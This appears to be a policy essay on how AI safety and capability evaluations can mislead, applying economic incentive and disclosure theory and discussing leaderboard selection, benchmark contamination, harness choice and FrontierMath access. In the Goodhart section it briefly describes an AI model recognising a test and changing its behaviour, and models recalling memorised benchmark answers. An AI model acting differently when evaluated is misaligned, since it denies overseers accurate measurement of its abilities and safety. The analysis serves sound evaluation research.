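The risk of leaks is a reason to limit who sees what. METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename with colleagues who work on them directly. Developers have considered banning evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but it would be harmful if it covered whole organisations, because the field has only a few dozen of them and no single evaluator could examine several companies by the same method. Others propose that the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators. This might deter theft, but it would also discourage employees from criticising the company in front of a colleague. Logging the files that evaluators open would do less damage.

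Secrecy is a poor reason for a developer to choose which employees an evaluator may interview, because the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement and the developer can still redact what is published. METR offered companies the right to withdraw silently to get them to take part, which also has little to do with secrecy. If the law required companies to take part, METR would no longer have to offer that right.

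## Why knowledge that cannot be checked shifts effort to what is measured

Even an evaluator who is free to publish everything can report only what they could check, so outsiders reward the developer for that part of its work, for example by buying the model with the better score or letting it launch sooner. The developer must decide how much of its limited safety staff's time to spend on work that outsiders will see. Economists studied similar decisions, mostly by employees, long before AI companies faced them.

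### Two tasks and one budget of time

In the standard theory, an employer pays a worker for effort t that the employer can't observe. The employer sees only a measure x = t + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error with variance σ². Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a wage with a fixed part and a part that rises by α for each unit of x. A higher α makes the worker try harder, but it also makes their pay depend more on ε, and a risk-averse worker wants compensation for that risk.

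The worker adds effort until the cost of the next unit equals α. The employer chooses α to maximise the value of the work minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk, which is ½rα²σ². With one task, the best rate is:

α = B′ / (1 + r·C″·σ²)

Here B′ is the value of one more unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and C″ is how quickly each further unit of effort becomes harder for the worker. If all three equal 1, the best rate is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.2 for a measure with a variance of 4. The best rate therefore falls as the measure gets noisier, but it never reaches zero.

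A second task changes this. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The best reward for the measured task becomes:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured effort, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The top of the fraction is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. If the tasks make each other easier, the ratio is negative and the reward should be higher than it would be for a single task.

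Suppose a developer has ten units of staff time for safety, and that

real safety = 0.4 × measured work + 1.0 × unmeasured work.

The measured work might be improving refusals on familiar kinds of test prompt, and the unmeasured work might be investigating a model's strange behaviour when the company uses it internally. Splitting the ten units of effort evenly gives real safety of 0.4 × 5 + 1.0 × 5 = 7. If outsiders reward only the measured work and the developer cares only about that reward, it moves all ten units there, and real safety falls by 43%, to 4. Measured work has doubled, so an outsider who saw only that work would think the company had become safer.

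The weights are invented, and the conclusion depends on what the company was doing before. If it had been doing no safety work, the reward would raise real safety from 0 to 4. A reward might also lead the company to hire more staff, though it would need 17.5 units of measured work, 75% more than its original budget, to bring real safety back to 7. With these weights, a reward improves real safety only if each extra unit of measured work displaces less than 0.4 units of unmeasured work. Some displacement is likely when the same few specialists do both kinds of work. But the two can also help each other, for example when staff who build a test learn something about the model that the test doesn't measure.

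Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not their attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the contractor can move time freely between the two, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for the fixed fee, which they defend by pointing out that people may enjoy their work up to a point.

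### Other reasons to work on safety

The contractor doesn't care which task they do, so even a tiny bonus moves all their effort. AI developers, though, have their own reasons to care about safety. Suppose a developer values each unit of real safety at k, and outsiders add a reward of a for each unit of measured work. A unit of measured work is then worth 0.4k + a to the developer, and a unit of unmeasured work is worth k. The developer gains by moving staff to measured work only if a is greater than 0.6k. If k is 1, a reward of 0.5 leaves all the staff on unmeasured work, and a reward of 0.7 moves them all to measured work. Real companies would shift staff more gradually, because the first hours on a task usually achieve more than the last.

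The theory's prediction about AI therefore depends on how large the outside rewards are compared with the developer's own concern for safety.

Economists have long treated reputations and brand names as private devices that make companies keep their promises without an outside enforcer, as Klein and Leffler (1981) explain in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. This works only if customers eventually find out when a promise is broken. They will soon notice if a coding model deletes their files, but they may never notice that a model would help one user in a million to make a weapon, so reputation gives the developer much less reason to fix the second problem.

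Liability can give developers a reason to prevent harms that customers don't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees, who use their employer's assets, with contractors, who own their assets and bear any loss in value. Because owners already have a reason to maintain their assets, a strong reward for short-term output is less likely to make them neglect maintenance. The fast-food industry fits this pattern. Franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause is more like the franchisee, because it bears the cost of neglected safety work even though no one measures that work.

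But Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that ownership becomes less attractive the more the asset's value depends on chance. From a developer's point of view, a rare catastrophe is largely a matter of chance. A court may also be unable to trace the harm to a particular model, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay.

The employees who signed the petition on slowing AI development presumably care about more than test scores, and executives would suffer from a catastrophe too. But managers set the budgets, and most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. A developer can therefore sincerely care about safety and still care less than the public would want.

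A developer can also make the wrong choice without being cynical. Its managers may not know that unmeasured work is worth two and a half times as much as measured work. They see scores rise after measured work and nothing obvious happen after unmeasured work, so they may believe they are moving staff to where they do the most good.

### When silence counts as bad news

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives a reason to worry less about this choice. He imagined a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can't lie about it, and can prove it at no cost. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. For the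 same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, the seller might as well disclose the exact number.

Suppose developers' safety results range evenly from 0 to 100, and at first only those with results above 90 publish them. The rest average 45, so outsiders value each of them at 45, and any silent developer with a higher result gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining ones average 22.5, and everyone above that publishes too. This continues until every developer with a result above zero has published. Economists call this unravelling.

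*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misstate them. If the buyer can take in only a few, the salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A system card that highlights five results out of 20 would not mislead a reader who reasons this way and knows that the other 15 exist.

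That condition is hard to meet. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an outside evaluator can rarely do. Grossman's argument also covers only claims that someone can check, such as the number of oranges in a box. His example of a claim it doesn't cover is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong is closer to the doctor's, so outsiders can't learn much from whether the developer makes it.

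Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers later models in which publishing reduces the company's value by some amount c. A company whose result is exactly at the threshold T for publishing does equally well either way, so T − c must equal the average of all results below T. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing would harm a developer by the equivalent of ten points, perhaps by helping competitors, it keeps any result below 20 private. Outsiders should then value a silent developer at 10, which is low but above the worst possible result of 0. If the harm is 50 points or more, no one publishes, and outsiders can infer nothing from silence. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it gave a commercial reason for redacting METR's autumn report.

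### When outsiders can't tell whether there was a test

The apple seller knows what is in the box, but a developer may never have run a particular test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

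Let p be the share of developers without results, and suppose again that results range evenly from 0 to 100. Outsiders expect 50 from a developer that has not run the test. Developers with results above a threshold T publish them, and the others stay silent. At the threshold, publishing and silence must be worth the same, so T equals the average value of all the silent developers:

T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

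The 50p comes from developers without results. The other term on top comes from those who hide theirs. They make up a share T/100 of the developers with results, and their average result is T/2. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 200pT − 10,000p = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If half of developers have results, p is 0.5 and T is about 41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have nothing to report and about 207 are hiding a result below 41, so 29% of the silent ones are hiding something. If 90% have results, p is 0.1 and T is about 24. Then 100 have nothing to report and about 216 are hiding a result below 24, so 68% of the silent ones are hiding something. The number of developers who hide results barely changes, but a silent developer is more than twice as likely to be hiding one.

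An evaluator can therefore help outsiders by confirming that a test took place, even if the contract forbids publishing the score. Outsiders then know that the developer has a result, so Grossman's reasoning applies again. This is another reason to let evaluators disclose that something was redacted.

Bad news from elsewhere can also lead a developer to publish a result it was hiding. Suppose a developer withholds a result of 35 because outsiders estimate 41 when it publishes nothing. If independent researchers then find a fault that lowers that estimate to 25, the developer gains by publishing its 35. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests that investors can sometimes tell from such a disclosure that a company had been withholding information, because it suddenly has evidence that things are better than people feared. Similarly,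 an AI developer that answers outside criticism with an old internal test gives outsiders reason to infer that it had withheld the test.

These models predict that ordinary companies will stay silent more often than they do. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. In the models, managers care only about the company's short-term value. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear that shareholders will sue if they conceal a problem. AI developers also publish bad news, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters.

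### The incentive not to look

In the plain version of Dye's model, a developer would be wrong to avoid running a test just to keep bad results from evaluators. If half of developers have results, a developer that hasn't run the test is worth 41.4. One that runs it can publish a high result and hide a low one, so it gets the higher of its result and 41.4. This averages 50 + T²/200, or 58.6, where T is 41.4. Running the test is therefore worth about 17 points before its cost.

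Developers without results lose as much in total as the others gain, since the average across all developers is still 50. Some companies might therefore spend money on tests mainly to look better than their rivals. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), a later article on the same kind of model, treats it as an open question whether sellers do too much or too little testing and reporting when both are costly.

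The incentive changes if developers have to publish every result but don't have to run the test. Outsiders then know that a silent developer has no result, so they value it at 50. A developer that runs the test also gets 50 on average, but may get much less. Suppose that a result below 20 also delays the launch, which is as bad for the developer as losing 30 points. There is a one-in-five chance of this, so the expected loss is six points, and running the test is worth 44 on average, compared with 50 for not running it. A developer with private reasons to expect a bad result would expect to lose even more by running the test.

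Liability can have a similar effect if courts treat a company that knew about a danger more harshly than one that did not. This encourages developers to fix the faults they know about, but it also discourages them from looking for more. A duty to run a test would remove the incentive to skip it, though a developer could still run it half-heartedly. An outsider who sees that a result is missing usually can't tell whether the developer avoided the test, ran out of time or never thought of it. An evaluator with outside-the-box access could ask to see emails about a cancelled test, which might show the reason.

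Choosing what to work on and choosing what to publish can also reinforce each other. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) combines theories of both choices in a model of a manager who can decide whether to disclose a performance measure. The manager still puts too much into the activities that affect the measure, and this in turn affects the decision to disclose it. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to publish only good scores has less reason to worry about a test it might fail and more reason to work on one where it could excel.

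### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Both theories describe what companies will choose to do, but a measure can also become misleading without anyone trying to influence it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law comes from selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly related to ability, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players. If half the variation in safety scores comes from real differences between models and half from chance, a model that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. A customer who chooses the top-scoring model will tend to be disappointed, even if its developer has done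 nothing wrong. The customer can correct for this by discounting high scores, which is easy if they know how noisy the scores are, but much harder if the developer has privately tried many versions and published the luckiest one.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. If a model's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rises from 60% to 90%, the model probably gives dangerous help less often. But to raise the rate from 99% to 100%, the developer might have to make the model refuse many harmless questions from doctors and vaccine researchers. Data from the usual range would give little warning of this, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

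In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated because a third factor affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of an AI model's answers as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a system that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with system cards. If careful developers write long ones, length is a sign of care, but a careless developer can write a longer card without taking more care.

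In adversarial Goodhart, someone works against the measure, for example by training a model on the test questions. An AI model could also do this itself, by recognising a test and changing its behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this possibility because its models were too weak, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were capable enough to do this.

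Only this last form implies deliberate gaming. The other three can also produce a gap between a developer's scores and its models' real safety, so such a gap is weak evidence of bad faith. An evaluator can sometimes tell the forms apart. If the gap comes from lucky selection, testing the same model again should shrink it. If scores stay high on the public questions but fall on new, equally difficult ones, the model has probably learned something specific to the test, but the developer may have included the questions in its training data by accident. To establish intent, the evaluator would need records of what the staff knew and decided.

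Moving staff from unmeasured to measured work doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, count such a shift as gaming when a company neglects valuable work that outsiders find hard to measure. But in the ten-unit example, each hour of measured work still adds 0.4 to real safety, and the loss comes from the work staff have stopped doing. Calling the shift gaming seems fair only if the managers know about that loss.

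How much harm a flawed measure does also depends on its largest errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure very high depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often that gap is very large. Pushing further is useless for the goal in the weak version of the law and harmful in the strong version. Long tails make harm more likely, because the highest scores may then come mostly from extreme errors in the measure. A test that is accurate for typical models can therefore be misleading about the model with the highest score.

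### Rewards that distort less

The simplest remedy, as with the contractor's fixed fee, is to make less depend on the score. A regulator could treat a test result as a reason to investigate instead of an automatic condition for release, and a customer could ignore small differences on a leaderboard. The developer would then gain less by moving staff to measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that weak rewards also make sense if workers waste effort manipulating the measure. But weak rewards also give a developer that does little safety work less reason to start. They suit companies that already want to do the unmeasured work, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies those are.

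Evaluators can also keep their criteria secret. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues analyse a version of this idea in which an agent divides effort between two tasks and only the agent knows which is easier. If the principal announces a fixed reward for each task, at least one type of agent neglects one of the tasks. The principal can instead commit to choosing at random, after the agent has done the work, which task will earn the higher reward.

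Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between two tests, and evaluators will toss a coin to decide which one counts. If the developer puts everything into one test, it scores 10 or 0 with equal probability. If it divides the effort evenly, it scores 5 for certain. The average is 5 either way, so a developer that dislikes risk divides its effort, while one that doesn't mind risk has no reason to.

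The drawback of this uncertainty is that an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent's dislike of risk is too weak to make them work on both tasks, or if the principal has too little need for balanced effort. Developers clearly have private knowledge, and balance matters in safety because one serious weakness can defeat several good safeguards. Developers' attitude to risk is less certain. A company with many products might tolerate one bad score, but probably not a surprise that delays its main model.

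Secret criteria can only encourage work that evaluators are able to test, as they are with both tests in the coin toss example. If no test covers the investigation of strange internal behaviour, choosing tests at random gives the developer no additional reason to do it. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to judge whether the tests are good. SecureBio's private questions are a modest form of secrecy, since developers know the general subject but not the questions themselves.

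Adding a second measure can help if it captures work that the first one misses. Suppose evaluators inspect a sample of internal records and detect a quarter of the unmeasured work. To reward an hour of that work as much, on average, as an hour of measured work, they would have to reward each hour they detect four times as much. This would also multiply the effect of any inspection error on the reward by four, and the variance from such errors by 16. A crude second measure can therefore make a developer's rewards depend heavily on chance.

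The way evaluators combine measures also affects where a developer puts its effort. If they average the scores on two tests, a developer with 10 and 0 does as well as one with 5 and 5. If they use the lower score, the first developer gets 0 and the second gets 5. A developer would then gain little from excelling at one test while neglecting the other, although it could still neglect anything that neither test covers. Ederer and colleagues cite earlier work by MacDonald and Marx that supports using the lower score. In that work, the more the principal needs success on both tasks, the more the best reward for success on one depends on success on the other.

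Holmstrom and Milgrom's last remedy is to separate the jobs. They found that an employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the remaining tasks, with weak rewards. A developer could have one team prepare for outside tests and another investigate problems that no test covers, with a fixed budget and no targets for scores. This would stop individual researchers from shifting their effort to measured work. The company's executives could still cut the second team's budget to expand the first, so outsiders would need to see that budget and any changes to it to know whether the separation was real.

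## Tuning and selection in published capability scores

Outsiders can rarely see a developer's budgets, but they can see its scores on public tests of coding, mathematics and conversation. These scores measure capability, so a high score is not evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests or behaves well unsupervised. They are still useful here because researchers have closely studied how they come to overstate a model's ability.

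A published score can overstate a model's ability in three ways. The model may have seen the test questions or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. The developer may have trained it on material that resembles the test, so that it improves at little besides that kind of question. Or the developer may have tested many versions of the model and published only the best result. All three can happen without bad intentions. For example, practice on similar material can teach a real skill, and every company has to choose one version to release.

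### The best of 27 attempts

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and the random errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest score will be 2.0 standard deviations above the versions' true level. A developer that publishes only that score gains this much from measurement noise, without improving the model. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50.

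*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Visitors to the Arena type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two models' strengths. On the usual scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of the time.

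Singh and colleagues identified the private versions by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so they may have attributed some wrongly. They also found 16 more Meta versions on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not show that Meta had picked the highest.

To test whether selection could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about ten points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

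LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to raise a published score when a developer tests several variants and reports only the best result.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that selection could add about 100 points. Their paper gives that figure for ten versions in one place, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would imply roughly ten points for 27 versions. Even a ten-point gain could change the order of closely ranked models.

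LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but it shrinks slowly if the Arena keeps counting the old votes. If a version's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 will on average leave it about ten points too high, and it takes 18,000 new votes to reduce the error to two points. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and still get about three-quarters of the benefit of testing 27. Ranking the released model only on votes cast after its release would remove this bias.

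Versions of a model also differ in real ways, and LMArena thinks it is good if its votes help a company find the best one. This is reasonable for a company that wants to please people like the Arena's visitors, but the version those visitors like best may not be the best at medical questions or long documents. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but one score.

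Meta entered one version of Llama 4 on the public leaderboard and released a different one. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but Llama 4 was at least one exception. New votes can't make such a score accurate for the released model, because they also go to the version that the public can't use.

### Practice on the Arena's own questions

Entering private versions also brings a company more data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly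 about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, and adding their 8.9% brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful practice because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much this practice could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

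LMArena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but a match among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena prompts. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts, and MMLU might not detect that improvement. The experiment does show that a modest amount of practice can more than double one score while another stays flat. Singh and colleagues thought it likely that companies had trained their models this way, but the experiment is not evidence that any did.

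Singh and colleagues and LMArena both had something at stake. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the research began after one of its models seemed to appear less often than its rivals'. LMArena, defending its product, said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, which may mean that few of those labs knew they could enter them.

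### Faulty questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives the description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers remove flawed problems from an earlier set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many flawed problems remained in the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not request.

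The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best result at the time. But models did solve some nearly impossible problems, which is how OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a parameter name that was missing from the description, and the model's chain of thought showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

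OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a repair from little more than the problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that models from three developers had seen at least some of the answers. It doesn't show that anyone put them in the training data on purpose, because the projects are public and developers commonly train on public code. OpenAI also published no estimate of how many points contamination had added, so its evidence doesn't fully support its claim that better scores no longer meant better programming.

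OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete repair. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

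In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14.4 percentage points of the best score came from broken ones. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault the engineers found was tests so lax that an incomplete solution can pass. Even if the best model passed all of those, at least five points came from lucky guesses, remembered answers or tasks that were flawed but still solvable.

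OpenAI audits these tests but also competes on them. It chose the SWE-bench Verified sample by looking for problems that its own model failed, which helps to find tests that reject correct answers but is poorly suited to finding those that accept wrong ones. A developer could also retire a test when a rival takes the lead. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and it exposed faults in a test it had built, a model it sold and advice it had given, but an independent group would still be a better judge of which tests to retire.

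### One model, two scores

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out, and a harness is the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

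The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% is the best of six results with the Provider Adapter, but selection explains little of the gap because the other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed. OpenAI chose the example, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its general point.

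Both scores are valid, but comparing one with the other is misleading. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools would get. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave prominence to the 99.9% Provider Adapter score, and news coverage compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it made this mistake itself. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an impressive improvement.

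In a safety evaluation, the higher score usually matters more, because a capability score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Faulty tests also matter for safety because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is, while contamination does the opposite.

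A company wants a high coding score to attract customers, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may let it launch sooner. Evidence that companies seek high leaderboard scores therefore doesn't show that they understate dangerous abilities, though they could do so by similar means, such as choosing a weak harness or reporting the least capable of several versions.

### FrontierMath and hidden answers

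Test authors can hide the answers from developers to prevent contamination, but this is hard when a developer pays for the test. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems by Epoch AI. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see nearly all of them with their solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them.

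In reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch representative said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check such a promise. Epoch also said it was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the questions. A company that has the questions could practise on similar ones or hire mathematicians to solve them.

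Epoch withheld a larger share of Tier 4, a later and harder set, than of Tiers 1–3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, but Epoch withheld the other 20 completely. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems but solutions to only 237 of them.

Epoch could therefore compare scores on withheld and visible problems, as SecureBio does with its private questions. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same Tier 4 pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the visible problems and 50% of the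 withheld ones.

These results are reassuring about Tier 4 but inconclusive. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. The comparison also assumes that both groups are equally difficult. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access to the rest. Epoch could check this by testing models from developers that have seen none of the problems. If those models' scores differ between the groups by as much as OpenAI's do, the cause is probably difficulty.

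In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which now has 43 problems. If that figure includes the withheld problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them, so access to the other problems explains very little of its score.

Few outsiders could check the secret problems for errors. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In June 2026, it corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier scores, including those in the comparisons above, came from the uncorrected set.

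New questions stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores hard to compare over time. They also have to be new in substance, as the repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena show. Epoch AI has tried another approach, using problems that no mathematician has solved. It includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, according to *About FrontierMath*. No answer exists for a model to memorise, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems, and such a test can't distinguish between models that all fail.

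Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent selection if the developer learns each version's score. A developer could submit 27 versions without seeing any of the questions and publish the best result. The evaluator can report how many versions the developer tried, or retest the chosen version on questions that weren't used to choose it.

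## Whether safety measures track safety

Epoch AI could find out which of its FrontierMath problems were faulty because mathematics problems have right answers. Safety tests have no such answer key, so someone has to decide which harm matters, which situations represent it, which behaviour to count and how much of it is too much. Any of these decisions can make the score a poor measure of the harm, even if the evaluator marks every answer correctly.

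### How a harm becomes a refusal rate

Researchers usually score a model's safety by how often it refuses harmful requests, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). An evaluator who worries that people will use a chatbot to hurt others can't observe this harm directly, so they write prompts that ask for something dangerous or illegal and count the refusals. The developer compares the refusal rate with a threshold before claiming, for example, that the model has strong safeguards. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that developers use refusal rates from tests such as JailbreakBench directly in their published documents.

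JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, and a refusal rate weights them equally. A model that refuses 99 but gives expert help with the most dangerous one scores 99%. A model that refuses 90 and answers the other ten with facts available in any public library scores 90%, though it may well be safer.

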